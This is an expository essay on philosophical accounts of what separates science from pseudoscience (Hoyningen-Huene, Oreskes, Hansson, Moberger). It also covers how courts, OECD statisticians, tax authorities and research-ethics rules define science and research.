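An elaborate astrological system can be surprisingly systematic in its descriptions. Hoyningen-Huene counts a precise description as more systematic than a vague one because it distinguishes more possible cases, as a thermometer reading does. A modern horoscope places ten heavenly bodies in twelve signs, which gives up to 12¹⁰ (about 62 billion) combinations, though many can't occur because Mercury and Venus always stay close to the sun. Everyday vocabulary for personality distinguishes far fewer types. The astrological distinctions are worthless if they don't correspond to anything about people, but they would still be systematic.

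Hoyningen-Huene's book defines knowledge as belief that is well established, widely held "in the relevant community" and not regarded as tentative or falsified. Astrological doctrines may count as knowledge under this definition if astrologers are the relevant community. Hoyningen-Huene could exclude astrology by requiring truth or good evidence instead, but he would then be excluding it for a reason other than how systematic it is.

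### Imitation science

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes thinks whole movements exploit this gap. In *Systematicity is necessary but not sufficient* (2019), she argues that homeopathy, creationism and climate change denial are all highly systematic, although most scientists and philosophers don't accept them as science. She calls them "facsimile sciences" because they copy the appearance of science.

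The imitation of science can be quite thorough. In the 1990s the organisers of the Oregon petition, which denied that greenhouse gases were a danger, sent it out with an article formatted like one from the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The Academy had to announce that it was not involved. Opponents of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change set up a "Nongovernmental" panel, which publishes long reports. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, issued an "addendum" to a US government climate report under almost the same title. Creationists have a research institute and a society for biologists, and in 2008 a review article that credited a "mighty creator" passed peer review at the journal *Proteomics*, which then stopped its publication because of plagiarism rather than the reference to a creator.

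Industry has often paid for facsimile science. Oreskes traces some methods of climate denial to tobacco companies, which emphasised scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. Money can directly buy many of the nine dimensions, including large datasets, good graphs, conferences and footnotes. Not all facsimile science is commercial, though, and Oreskes doesn't think all its promoters are malicious.

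A reviewer of Oreskes's paper suggested that creationism isn't really systematic, because creationists subordinate observations to authority and their claims can't be tested. Oreskes replied that the argument becomes circular if "systematic" includes every virtue that a pseudoscience lacks, and that Hoyningen-Huene's nine dimensions don't mention testability. She is right about the danger of circularity, but she somewhat understates the dimension he calls the defence of knowledge claims, under which his paper briefly mentions testing theories by experiment and statistics. He can fairly say that creationists do badly in that dimension. They may still do well in most of the others, and he gives no reason why this one should outweigh them.

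### Comparing fields over time

Hoyningen-Huene had already conceded in 2007 that a pseudoscience may look much like a science at any given moment. He therefore compared how fields develop over time. Scientists keep trying to make their field more systematic wherever they can, for example by measuring more accurately, finding new sources or excluding rival explanations. He expected pseudosciences to differ in three ways. Their followers keep applying the same ideas to the same kinds of case. They rarely test their own basic assumptions, even when statistical tests would be easy, and leave that to outsiders. Most of the changes they make are defences against criticism. Lakatos had also judged theories by their progress, but he looked for successful new predictions, which many historians never make. Hoyningen-Huene's broader standard also counts other improvements, such as a historian's discovery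 of a better archive.

Hoyningen-Huene's account works well for astrology and for creationism, whose promoters mostly respond to what biologists do. Homeopathy fits less neatly, because homeopaths do test their treatments. In a 2014 systematic review of randomised trials, Robert Mathie of the British Homeopathic Association and his colleagues reported a small benefit from individually prescribed remedies, but warned that the evidence was of low or unclear quality. Australia's medical research council considered more than 1,800 studies of homeopathy, rejected all but 225 as too small or too poorly designed, and found no good evidence that it works better than a placebo. Hoyningen-Huene can still point out that the doctrine has hardly changed despite all this testing.

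Industry-funded work is the hardest case for Hoyningen-Huene, because a rich sponsor can pay for development too. Tobacco companies financed much competent research into other possible causes of disease, and it became more extensive and sophisticated over the years. A historian who looked only at those studies would see a field growing steadily more systematic. Hoyningen-Huene can reply that he expects a science to become more systematic in every dimension where this is feasible, and that the companies could have investigated openly whether cigarettes cause cancer but avoided it. But this reply requires knowing which questions the researchers should have asked, and an outsider may find that out only decades later, when a court forces the company to open its files.

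The comparison over time therefore answers part of Oreskes's objection. It can expose an imitation that has long existed beside a real science of the same subject, but it is much less useful against a new and well-funded one. Bschir and colleagues leave open whether it works against this century's pseudosciences. It also doesn't exclude the detective or the chess player from science. Since 1900 the police have added fingerprints, blood groups and DNA to their methods, and chess players have gone from printed handbooks to computer analysis. Both activities have become more systematic in nearly every dimension that applies to them, and have done so faster than some of the humanities.

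## Science as the most reliable knowledge available

Being systematic helps researchers avoid error, so one could define science by the reliability of its results instead of by its methods. Sven Ove Hansson did this in a 2013 chapter, "Defining Pseudoscience and Science". He wrote that science in the broad sense is "the practice that provides us with the most ..." statements "that can be made, at the time being," on "subject matter covered by ...". By "most reliable" he meant having the most epistemic warrant. The subject matter he listed is nature, human beings, societies, the things people build and the things they construct in thought, which would include numbers.

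### The definition clause by clause

Because Hansson defines science as a practice, research can fail and still be science. A physicist looking for a new particle may report a trace that turns out to be a detector fault. Her report is far from reliable, but she takes part in a practice that supplies the most reliable statements in physics. In *Scientific Expertise is Needed to Identify Pseudoscience*, Hansson (2024) restates the definition for individual sciences such as biology and chemistry, and explicitly includes both the knowledge and the activities that create it.

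Hansson's definition of science as the most reliable knowledge available doesn't specify a method, so each discipline can keep its own. Mathematicians get their most reliable statements from proofs, and historians get theirs from comparing documents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as an advantage that the definition works across disciplines with very different methods. The definition also still applies when a discipline changes its methods. Before the 1940s, doctors mostly judged a treatment by describing a series of patients who had received it, and now they expect a randomised trial where one is possible. A definition that required randomised trials would exclude nearly all earlier medicine, whereas Hansson's requires doctors to use whatever gives the most reliable answer available at the time. But it doesn't establish that a trial is more reliable than a testimonial,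 which medical researchers had to work out for themselves.

The words "at the time being" in Hansson's definition mean that whether a statement counts as scientific depends on when it is made. In the late eighteenth century, someone could say that Newton's laws hold for all bodies at all speeds without being a pseudoscientist. Hansson thinks that someone who knows about relativity and still says this today probably is one. Some philosophers have wanted a timeless distinction. R. G. A. Dolby argued in 1987 that if doctrines resembling creationism counted as science in the early eighteenth century, there is a case for counting creationism as science now. This doesn't follow on Hansson's definition, because biologists and geologists have learned a great deal since then.

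The last clause looks circular, because we can hardly know which disciplines belong to the "community of knowledge disciplines" if we don't know which ones are sciences. The circularity does less harm than it seems to, because the clause only settles which topics are in question. Astrologers make claims about personality, a topic the community covers. They fail the definition because psychologists can make more reliable statements about personality, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether astrology is a knowledge discipline.

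The clause matters more for topics at the edge of the academic world. Hansson notes that conjurers, not academics, have collected the best available knowledge about conjuring, and he says much the same of football, chess and violin playing. He leaves these out of science because of their subject, however reliable the knowledge is. To apply that rule, we need a list of the disciplines. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Remarks on Hansson’s model of value-dependent scientific corpus*, describes them as collaborating with and respecting each other, which at least avoids the word "science". But homeopaths and astrologers may respect each other too, so we would have to start from a discipline we already trust, such as physics, and add the others that physicists rely on. Even that would not give us the right list, because physicists also rely on glassblowers.

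### Poor knowledge and rejected truths

Around 1800, doctors routinely used treatments that we now know to be useless or dangerous. If their knowledge was still the best anyone had, Hansson's definition counts the medicine of the time as a science. This seems fair to doctors who were doing what they could, but rather generous, because some information on any topic must be the best available, however poor it is. Requiring a minimum standard of reliability would avoid this problem but would probably also exclude young sciences.

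It can also be hard to say who had the best knowledge. During the cholera epidemic of 1854, about one in six cholera patients died at the London Homoeopathic Hospital, compared with about half at the nearby Middlesex Hospital. The patients may have differed, but ordinary treatment probably also did harm. If so, the most reliable knowledge about treating cholera may have been that doctors should do less, which neither hospital taught.

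Semmelweis, whose handwashing rule cut deaths from childbed fever, is a harder case for the definition, because many leading doctors rejected his explanation. Hansson's 2013 wording refers to statements that "can be made", not to statements that experts accept. On that reading, Semmelweis's claim that doctors carried the disease on their hands was already part of science in 1848, because he had the figures to support it. If "most reliable" means what experts at the time considered most reliable, the claim became part of science only decades later. The first reading is better, since experts can misjudge the evidence they have. But it also means that asking experts won't always reveal the most reliable knowledge.

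### Research and other fact-finding

Science is a fact-finding practice, like journalism and car repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the difference between science and pseudoscience to the difference between accurate and inaccurate journalism. A reporter who prints only the quotations that suit her story makes the same mistake as a homeopath who mentions only the patients who recovered.

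Reliability therefore can't separate research from repair. A good mechanic's statement about why this car stalls is the most reliable one available, and cars are among the physical things that people build. Hansson can exclude her only by saying that no academic discipline covers the faults of particular cars, which is a fact about universities. Excluding her also fits badly with one of his reasons for using "science" broadly. He says that practices producing the most reliable information on their subject form an important category, and conjurers and mechanics belong to it as clearly as art historians do.

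Hansson's account of scientific knowledge may offer a better distinction. As Stamenkovic explains it, Hansson thinks of that knowledge as a single corpus, published in articles and textbooks, that people use for every purpose. People have limited minds and couldn't manage separate sets of beliefs for engineering, medicine and pure curiosity. A claim should therefore enter the corpus only when the evidence is good enough for its most demanding use. If a metallurgist measures the strength of an alloy, ten samples might satisfy someone putting up a shelf, but the claim also has to be safe for someone designing an aircraft wing. The person putting up the shelf can still act on the ten samples, as long as the standard for the corpus isn't lowered.

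Other fact-finders usually know how their results will be used. A mechanic needs enough evidence to decide which part to replace, a detective enough to convince a court, and a journalist enough to publish by the deadline. A historian who dates a siege doesn't know who will rely on the date or for what, so her evidence has to meet the standards of people she has never met. On this account, the mechanic would come closer to doing research if she noticed the same fault in forty cars and wrote it up for other garages.

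This separates the four people from the opening example fairly well, but there are exceptions. Chess players also publish analyses for anyone to use. Cavendish was surely doing research when he experimented on electric charge, but he kept the experiment out of the corpus. Stamenkovic also points out that scientists may be unable to foresee which use of a claim will be the most demanding. The model probably describes a typical aim of research rather than a necessary condition.

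### Three biochemists

Hansson built his definition of pseudoscience in steps. A natural first attempt says that something is pseudoscientific if it isn't scientific but its main promoters try to make it look scientific. The trouble is that a chemist who invents data to win a promotion meets both conditions, and hardly anyone would call her a pseudoscientist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three examples that show what is missing:

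1. A biochemist concludes from an experiment that a certain protein is essential to muscle contraction. Her colleagues agree that an experimental error produced the result.
2. A biochemist does one sloppy experiment after another, and always concludes that a certain protein has a role in muscle contraction that other scientists don't accept.
3. A biochemist does sloppy experiments on many different subjects, including the one in the first example, but promotes no unorthodox theory.

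Most people would say that the first and third biochemists do bad science and that only the second does pseudoscience. The third may do as many bad experiments as the second, but she has no doctrine that she keeps defending against the rest of her field.

This also explains why fraud usually isn't pseudoscience. Someone who fakes results to advance a career has no doctrine to spread, and usually wants the results to agree with accepted theory, because other laboratories would be more likely to check a surprising result. But fraud and pseudoscience can overlap. Hansson describes Andrew Wakefield's claims about the MMR vaccine, which helped build a movement against vaccination, as fraud, pseudoscience and "quackery".

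The next step deals with people who don't want the name of science. Hansson imagines two astrologers who make the same predictions. Astrofraudator calls them science, while Astromendax says only that they are reliable. It would be odd if just one of them were promoting a pseudoscience, so Hansson asks whether promoters claim the role of science, not whether they use the word. In its final form, his definition counts a statement as pseudoscientific if and only if it meets three conditions:

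1. It concerns something within the domain of science in the broad sense.
2. It is so unreliable that nobody can trust it at all.
3. It belongs to a doctrine that its main promoters present as the most reliable knowledge of the subject.

The first condition covers nonexistent things that scientists would study if they were real. Zoologists would study the Loch Ness monster, so claims that it exists can be pseudoscientific. The second condition allows for ordinary mistakes, such as a palaeontologist misdating a dinosaur by two million years. A creationist who says that dinosaurs lived alongside the first humans makes a much larger error.

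The second condition is strict enough to protect some dissenters. In 1912 the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart, citing matching rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. The forces he suggested were much too weak to move a continent, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a looser version of the condition, by which a claim need only conflict with the most reliable knowledge available. Drift might well have been a pseudoscience in 1920 by that version, but it wasn't by the stricter one, because the rocks and fossils gave geologists some reason to take it seriously.

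Kåre Letrud objected in 2019 that Hansson's definition still includes some bad science. His example, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is the discredited theory that pupils have different "learning styles". Letrud thinks that bad science consists of separate failures, which can take decades to correct, whereas a pseudoscience fails systematically. Hansson replied that pseudosciences are doctrines, and that they do so much harm because they resist correction. This resistance does seem to be the important difference. A palaeontologist who has mistaken a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's will probably change her mind when colleagues show her the evidence, but a committed creationist probably won't. But Hansson's reply relies on resistance to correction, which isn't part of any of the three conditions in his definition.

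### Faked warrant and careless belief

In 2022, Maarten Boudry, who distinguished the normative border of science from its territorial one, made a proposal centred on resistance and imitation. He accepts a definition much like Hansson's and asks how to recognise the things it covers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a theory can lack warrant in countless ways, but there are far fewer ways to create a false impression of warrant, and these are much the same in every field.

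One such trick is to choose only favourable examples. Another is to build an excuse into the theory, as conspiracy theorists do when they treat missing evidence as a sign of a thorough cover-up. A third is to invent a controversy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the creationist demand that schools "teach both theories", although biologists are not divided between the two.

Boudry's approach gives a reason for including each item on its list, which most lists of criteria don't. It also helps non-experts, who can notice a built-in excuse without having studied immunology. But the indicators are not proof. Le Verrier explained oddities in Mercury's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, which could look like an excuse to an outsider. And because a list of tricks identifies only imitations of science, it can't show whether mechanics or mathematicians, who aren't faking anything,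 are doing science.

Moberger (2020), in *Bullshit, Pseudoscience and Pseudophilosophy*, defines pseudoscience by the believer's conduct. He starts from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's analysis of bullshit. In Frankfurt's sense, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Moberger considers this too narrow to cover pseudoscience, because many astrologers sincerely want to be right but are careless, though his own view is sometimes summarised as the claim that pseudoscientists are indifferent to truth. He defines pseudoscience as bullshit about scientific questions, and bullshit as a culpable lack of epistemic conscientiousness, which typically appears as systematic errors such as cherry-picking and attacking caricatures of rival views.

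Like Hansson, Moberger separates pseudoscience from fraud, since a fraudster is a liar who knows that the data are false. But he denies that pseudoscience needs a deviant doctrine. He imagines a self-help book that defends its psychological claims with hand-picked anecdotes. Even if psychologists happen to accept every one of those claims, he says, the book is pseudoscientific. The two definitions therefore disagree about some cases:

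| Case | Hansson | Moberger |
|---|---|---|
| One experiment with an honest error | Bad science | Bad science |
| Sloppy experiments for one unorthodox theory | Pseudoscience | Pseudoscience, if careless enough |
| Sloppy experiments on many subjects, no theory | Bad science | Pseudoscience, if careless enough |
| Invented data that agree with accepted theory | Fraud | Fraud |
| True claims defended with hand-picked anecdotes | Not pseudoscience | Pseudoscience |

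Moberger asks why anyone would want to distinguish the third case, where the work is as careless as astrology, from pseudoscience. One answer is that the two need different remedies. The third biochemist's errors don't support each other, and she needs better training or a different job. The second has a theory that explains away her critics, and she may have followers. The self-help book is a better example for Moberger, because its readers have no good reason to believe what it says, even if it is true.

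His definition depends on blame, which can be hard to assign. A student who learns homeopathy from teachers she trusts, and who reads the journals they recommend, may be as conscientious as a medical student. If she isn't at fault, his definition doesn't count her belief as bullshit, though that doesn't make the remedies any more effective. Hansson's definition avoids this problem because it doesn't require judging her character.

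### Defining and diagnosing

In *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience*, Hansson (2025) argues that the word "demarcation" has misled philosophers. It literally refers to borders between countries, and since the early twentieth century it has mostly meant putting up the physical markers. Once the markers are in place, anyone can see which country a piece of land is in. Hansson thinks this image led philosophers to look for a criterion that works without knowledge of the subject. Popper's criterion, which depends only on the logical form of statements, is a clear example.

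Defining a disease and diagnosing it are separate tasks. Most people know what a bacterial disease is, but even a specialist can find it hard to tell whether a particular patient has one. Hansson proposes that, in the same way, philosophers should define pseudoscience and experts in each subject should diagnose it. For example, some people who deny that humans are warming the climate blame the sun. Logic alone can't refute that claim, so physicists had to analyse data on solar radiation to find that the sun can't account for the warming.

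Hansson finds two other faults in the border metaphor. A border separates only two things, so a line between science and pseudoscience doesn't show how pseudoscience differs from religion or metaphysics. A border also has no width, which encourages people to expect every case to be clear. He also considers the objection that borders suggest permanence, but doubts that this did much harm, since Kuhn and Lakatos both used the metaphor and still allowed for change.

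Hansson's survey of how people use "demarcation" is thorough, but it can't show that the word caused the mistakes. Laudan asked for precise necessary and sufficient conditions, but philosophers have long asked for the same when defining things that have no borders, such as knowledge. The division of labour is worth having whatever caused the mistakes. It suits Hansson's own definition of science especially well, because only specialists can say which statements in their field are most reliable.

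An old objection to leaving diagnosis to experts comes from Plato's *Charmides*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Socrates concludes that only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a false one. Anyone who wants to learn to tell them apart must then choose a teacher, and quacks also claim to be experts. Homeopaths have their own peer-reviewed journal, so an outsider who consults specialists in homeopathy will get a favourable answer.

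The best reply is that experts in one field can check another. Homeopaths hold that repeated dilution makes a remedy stronger. Suppose that one starts with a mole of some substance, which is about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and dilutes it a hundredfold *n* times, each time keeping a hundredth of the mixture. The expected number of original molecules left is

6 × 10²³ ÷ 100ⁿ

After 12 dilutions, the expected number of molecules left is 0.6, so there is probably at most one. After 30, a common number in homeopathy, it is 6 × 10⁻³⁷. A chemist can work this out without any training in homeopathy, and a patient can follow the sum. This doesn't fully solve Socrates's problem, because the patient still has to trust chemists about the size of molecules. But chemists' figures also have to work in factories and in other people's laboratories, so she has much more to go on than chemists' word. Even the right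 experts can get a diagnosis wrong, as Semmelweis's critics did.

### Agreement without criteria

Kuhn noticed that he and Popper agreed almost completely about which fields are sciences, although their criteria had little in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same pattern throughout the debate. Researchers in the knowledge disciplines are nearly unanimous that astrology, homeopathy, dowsing, creationism and Holocaust denial are pseudosciences, but philosophers disagree almost completely about the general criteria for telling science from pseudoscience. The entry treats this as a puzzle and a sign that important philosophical work remains.

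Some of this agreement is inevitable, because philosophers test their criteria on familiar cases such as astrology and revise or drop any that give the wrong answer. The entry also includes only the knowledge disciplines, and there would be less agreement if it included astrologers and homeopaths.

Hansson's distinction between defining and diagnosing explains more of the agreement about what counts as pseudoscience. Chemists reject homeopathy because of what they know about molecules, and historians reject Holocaust denial because of what they know about the documents. Neither group needs a general criterion, just as people could recognise gold long before anyone knew what an atom was. If this is right, agreement about the label should weaken where specialists disagree about the facts. Psychodynamic theories descended from Freud, the encyclopedia's main example of a disputed case, fit that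 prediction, since psychologists still argue about how well the evidence supports them.

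## Definitions of research in statistics, ethics rules, tax law and courts

Judges and officials often have to decide whether something is science or research before specialists agree about the facts, and they usually aren't specialists themselves. They rely on working definitions, which have legal or administrative force whether or not philosophers accept them.

### Creationism on trial

In March 1981 the governor of Arkansas signed a law that required state schools to give "balanced treatment" to "creation-science" and "evolution-science". Bishops, parents, a biology teacher and others sued under the US Constitution's ban on establishing a religion. In such cases, American courts then struck down a law unless it had a secular purpose, its main effect neither advanced nor inhibited religion, and it did not entangle the state too deeply with religion. The definition of science mattered for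 the second requirement, because if creation science was science, teaching it might do something besides promote religion.

The judge, William Overton (1982), in *McLean v. Arkansas Bd. of Ed*, listed five "essential characteristics" of science, which he drew mainly from the testimony of the philosopher Michael Ruse:

1. Natural law guides it.
2. Its explanations refer to natural law.
3. People can test it against the empirical world.
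4. Its conclusions are tentative.
5. It is falsifiable.

Overton found that creation science did not qualify as science. A sudden creation from nothing requires supernatural intervention, and he thought nobody could test such a claim. Members of the Creation Research Society also had to affirm that Genesis was historically and scientifically true, so their conclusions weren't tentative. But Overton accepted that Chandra Wickramasinghe, a witness for the state, had used scientific methods to argue that comets brought life to the earth, although most scientists rejected the idea.

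The list works badly as a general definition. Like Popper's criterion, it excludes mathematics and admits the mechanic's guess about the ignition coil, though Overton didn't have to rule on either case.

Laudan attacked the decision the same year. Creationists say that the earth is a few thousand years old and that a single flood shaped its geology. Geologists have tested both claims and found them false, and Laudan thought that calling creationism untestable protected it from being judged false. He also objected that scientists often establish that something happens long before they can explain it by a law. He didn't think tentativeness separated scientists from creationists either, since creationists had changed their minds about how much species can vary and many scientists are stubborn.

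Ruse replied that the Constitution stops states from teaching religion but not bad science. If the plaintiffs had argued, as Laudan wanted, that creation science was science that had failed its tests, Arkansas could have answered that no law forbids teaching a failed theory. Ruse also defended the criteria, arguing that creationists appeal to miracles, which lie outside natural law, whereas Darwin was looking for laws even where he hadn't found them.

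Laudan was right about the age of the earth. Even Wickramasinghe testified that "no rational scientist" would put it below a million years. But Overton had applied the word "untestable" mainly to creation from nothing, and Laudan's examples don't address that claim. Ruse was right about the law, but a definition isn't correct just because it is useful to the plaintiffs. The ruling also depended less on the definition than either of them suggested, because Overton had separately found that the law had a religious purpose, which was enough to strike it down. His evidence included a letter in which Paul Ellwanger, who drafted the model for the law, described the battle as one between "God and anti-God forces".

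### Expert witnesses and intelligent design

According to NCSE's *McLean v. Arkansas*, Overton's ruling was binding only in his district, though the Supreme Court considered it before reaching a similar decision in a later case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court addressed what scientific testimony a jury may hear. Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Their experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and unpublished reanalyses of other people's data. The lower courts had excluded this testimony because scientists didn't generally accept such methods.

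The Supreme Court decided that general acceptance should be only one consideration. A judge should also ask whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, and how often the technique gives wrong answers. The justices said that this list was not a definitive checklist. They cited Popper on falsifiability, but William Rehnquist, the chief justice, wrote that he was "at a loss" to know what falsifiability meant here, and he suspected that some trial judges would be too. When the case went back to the lower court, it rejected the families' experts again.

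In 1999 the Supreme Court required judges to check the reliability of testimony from experts who aren't scientists, as they already did for scientists. The case involved an engineer who had examined a burst tyre by eye and touch and blamed a manufacturing defect. The justices extended the duty because they saw no clear line between scientific and technical knowledge. A court therefore doesn't need to decide whether an expert witness, such as a mechanic, is a scientist. This is close to Laudan's advice to ask how well a claim is supported rather than whether it is scientific.

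But American courts still use the label "science" when a case is about religion in schools. In 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, voted to have pupils hear a statement that mentioned "gaps" in Darwin's theory and referred them to a book on intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), Judge John Jones ruled that intelligent design isn't science because it invokes supernatural causes, it treats evidence against evolution as evidence for design, and biologists had refuted its criticisms of evolution. Michael Behe, a biochemist and its best-known defender, conceded on the witness stand that astrology would also count as a scientific theory under his own looser definition.

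Laudan could have accepted Jones's third reason, because it concerns arguments that failed. The first reason is harder to defend as a general rule. In 2006 Herbert Benson and colleagues published a trial in which strangers prayed for patients having heart surgery, and the prayers did not reduce complications. The trial used ordinary medical methods to test a claim about divine help, so a reference to the supernatural doesn't always put a claim beyond testing. Such a reference still matters a great deal to a judge deciding whether a school is promoting religion.

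### The Frascati Manual

Courts mostly judge doctrines and testimony, but statisticians who measure a country's research have to judge activities, many of which have not produced a result yet. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published guidance for them since the 1960s, named after the Italian town where the first experts met. The current edition, the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), defines research and experimental development (R&D) as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge". The definition explicitly includes knowledge of people, culture and society, as well as work to find new applications for existing knowledge. It is meant to make countries' figures comparable. The figures also enter the national accounts, where statisticians now treat R&D as an investment rather than a running cost.

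An activity must meet five criteria, at least in principle:

- **Novel.** It aims at new findings. In business, these must be new to the firm and not already in use in its industry, so copying a rival's product doesn't count.
- **Creative.** It rests on ideas that aren't obvious, which excludes routine changes.
- **Uncertain.** Nobody can say exactly at the start what the result will be, or how much time and money it will take.
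- **Systematic.** Somebody plans it, budgets for it and keeps records.
- **Transferable and/or reproducible.** Other researchers could use or repeat the results, including negative ones.

"Systematic" means much less here than it did for Hoyningen-Huene. It mostly requires documentation, which suits statisticians because they can count only recorded spending.

The OECD explains the criteria partly by comparing similar activities. A routine autopsy to find the cause of a death is medical care, but a special study of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment is R&D. Recording daily temperatures isn't R&D, but developing a new way to measure temperature is. The OECD normally excludes artistic performance, because performers look for a new expression rather than new knowledge.

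The manual makes it fairly clear whether each of the four people in the opening example is doing R&D. Few of the philosophers' definitions are as easy to apply to them. The manual's examples of R&D include collecting data from a particle experiment and studying manuscripts to understand historical events, and its list of fields includes mathematics. It normally excludes fault-finding, so the mechanic's search doesn't count, although developing an original repair method as part of a project could.

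The OECD gets this result partly by relying on institutions. Research outside its listed fields doesn't count, and for philosophy and religious studies it suggests that statisticians may leave out work done outside recognised research institutions. Spinoza, who ground lenses for a living and turned down a university chair, might not have counted. Leaving him out would be a serious flaw in an account of what philosophy is, but it would barely affect a survey of national spending because he spent almost nothing on his work.

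Prospecting for minerals is a harder case. A geologist who drills for copper is trying to find out how things are, works to a plan, keeps records and can't know the result in advance. But the OECD strictly separates mineral exploration from R&D. The national accounts treat exploration as a separate asset, so including it in R&D would presumably count the same money twice. This is a good accounting reason to exclude it, but it is unrelated to how geologists gain knowledge.

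Statisticians can count a company's work as R&D even if the company hides the results from everyone else, provided that it records them for its own researchers. They want to know what the company spent on gaining knowledge, whether or not anyone else can use it. They would therefore count the unpublished drug trial that Bright and Heesen would call unscientific.

### Tax relief

A tax authority needs a definition of research to decide which companies get money back. In Britain, *The Research and Development (Prescribed Activities) Regulations 2023* (2023) provide that activities count as R&D for income tax purposes if and only if government guidelines treat them as R&D. This definition is stipulative, so a company can't win a claim by appealing to the ordinary meaning of the term.

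HMRC's *CIRD81910* (2023), a page from the British tax authority's manual, reproduces the guidelines. R&D takes place when a project seeks "an advance in science or technology", and it consists mainly of work that resolves scientific or technological uncertainty. Such uncertainty exists when a competent professional in the field couldn't readily find out or work out whether something is possible, or how to do it in practice. The advance must add to knowledge or capability in the whole field, not just the company's own. A company that unknowingly repeats a rival's work can still qualify if the rival's results aren't publicly available.

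In American tax law, uncertainty depends instead on the information available to the taxpayer. Under Treasury regulations, it exists when that information doesn't establish whether or how the taxpayer can develop a product, or what the design should be. In 2001 the Treasury issued a stricter rule that required the work to go beyond the common knowledge of skilled professionals, but it soon abandoned that rule.

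Suppose a bakery spends a year trying to make a gluten-free loaf that keeps for two weeks. Food scientists elsewhere know how to do this, but nobody at the bakery does. If its staff work it out through a series of proper experiments instead of copying another product, the bakery may well qualify for the American research credit. It wouldn't qualify for relief in Britain, because a competent professional could have told the staff the answer. The work also wouldn't count as R&D under the Frascati criteria if other bakeries already used the method.

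Both countries exclude the social sciences, the arts and the humanities. The British guidelines define science as "systematic study of the nature and behaviour of the physical and material universe" and specifically exclude economics. A company that employs a historian gets no relief for her research, however good it is. The American credit requires experiments that rely on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science.

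Since April 2023, a new theorem about prime numbers has counted as an advance in science under British tax rules. The earlier guidelines counted a mathematical advance only if it helped to represent the physical universe. *Update to meaning of R&D for tax purposes* (2023), published by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that the government had announced a year earlier that it would include pure mathematics. The government had changed what it was willing to pay for, without any new discovery about the nature of mathematics. The American rules don't name mathematics, so a company would probably struggle to claim for a theorem unconnected with computing or engineering.

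Only part of a project may qualify as R&D. HMRC's *CIRD81300* gives the example of a film studio that wants to preview silk costumes on digital actors. Working out how to keep the simulation stable when layers of cloth interact can be R&D, but designing how the garments look isn't. The same page describes a court case involving BE Studios, a software company that had presented its products as innovative. The judge held that innovation wasn't enough, because the company had not described any new scientific or technological knowledge.

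Companies don't always want to separate R&D from their other work. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025) describes how Amazon declined to report R&D separately to the American financial regulator, arguing that any dividing line would be imprecise because it develops and maintains its services at the same time. Yet Amazon's published accounts mention R&D tax credits, so it can evidently draw a line when a tax rule requires one, even if the line is somewhat artificial.

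### Research on people

The American rules that protect human research subjects are known as the Common Rule because many federal agencies share them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A federally supported study on people that meets this definition generally needs approval from a review board and the informed consent of its subjects, unless an exemption or waiver applies.

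The wording goes back to the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which Congress set up in 1974 after the press exposed the Tuskegee study. Government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease, while the men believed they were receiving care. The commission therefore had a strong reason to separate research from treatment. Its *Belmont Report* defines practice as interventions that aim solely to benefit a particular patient and have a reasonable chance of success, and research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and so contribute to generalizable knowledge. A surgeon who tries a new technique to save one patient isn't doing research merely because the technique is untested. But a board should review any activity that has an element of research.

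Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this a "segregation model" because it treats research and practice as separate sets of activities. They point out that the commission did not think ordinary practice was safe enough to leave alone. It leaned towards more oversight of practice too, but did not propose it, largely for political reasons. The line between research and practice therefore partly reflects what the commission thought it could achieve.

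Even two parts of the same government department define research differently. Marshall University compares the Common Rule's definition with that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which covers any experiment with a "test article", such as a new drug, and one or more people. If a doctor gives an unapproved drug to a single dying patient, the FDA regards this as a clinical investigation, but under the Common Rule it is treatment because the doctor isn't trying to learn anything general. The FDA's job is to control unapproved products, so it makes sense that its definition depends on the product rather than the doctor's aim.

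The word "generalizable" caused trouble for historians who interview living people. Some review boards treated oral history as research and wanted to approve the questions in advance. The current rule excludes oral history, journalism, biography and historical scholarship when they focus directly on the specific people the information is about. It also excludes criminal investigations. The government explained that historians and journalists have their own ethical codes, and that their duty to give the public an accurate portrait of a person outweighs their duty to protect that person from scrutiny. A reporter couldn't investigate a corrupt mayor, for example, if she had to avoid harming him. The exclusion is sensible, though the OECD counts historical scholarship as R&D.

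### The Michigan checklist

From 2003, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University led a programme in Michigan's intensive care units to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters, tubes that doctors insert into large veins. Staff followed a five-step checklist: washing their hands, covering the patient with sterile drapes, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible and removing catheters that were no longer needed. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Pronovost and his colleagues published results from 103 units in 2006, and American Medical News (2008) reported that infections fell by 66%.

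Foubister reports for the Commonwealth Fund, a health care foundation, that Pronovost submitted the project to the Hopkins review board before starting it, and the board decided it was exempt from full review. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule, investigated after a complaint. In July 2007 it sent Hopkins a letter finding non-compliance (OHRP 2007), and Hopkins later suspended data collection. Robert Wachter, a leading hospital physician, told The Hospitalist that it "defies common sense" to require as much protection for a checklist as for a potentially toxic drug.

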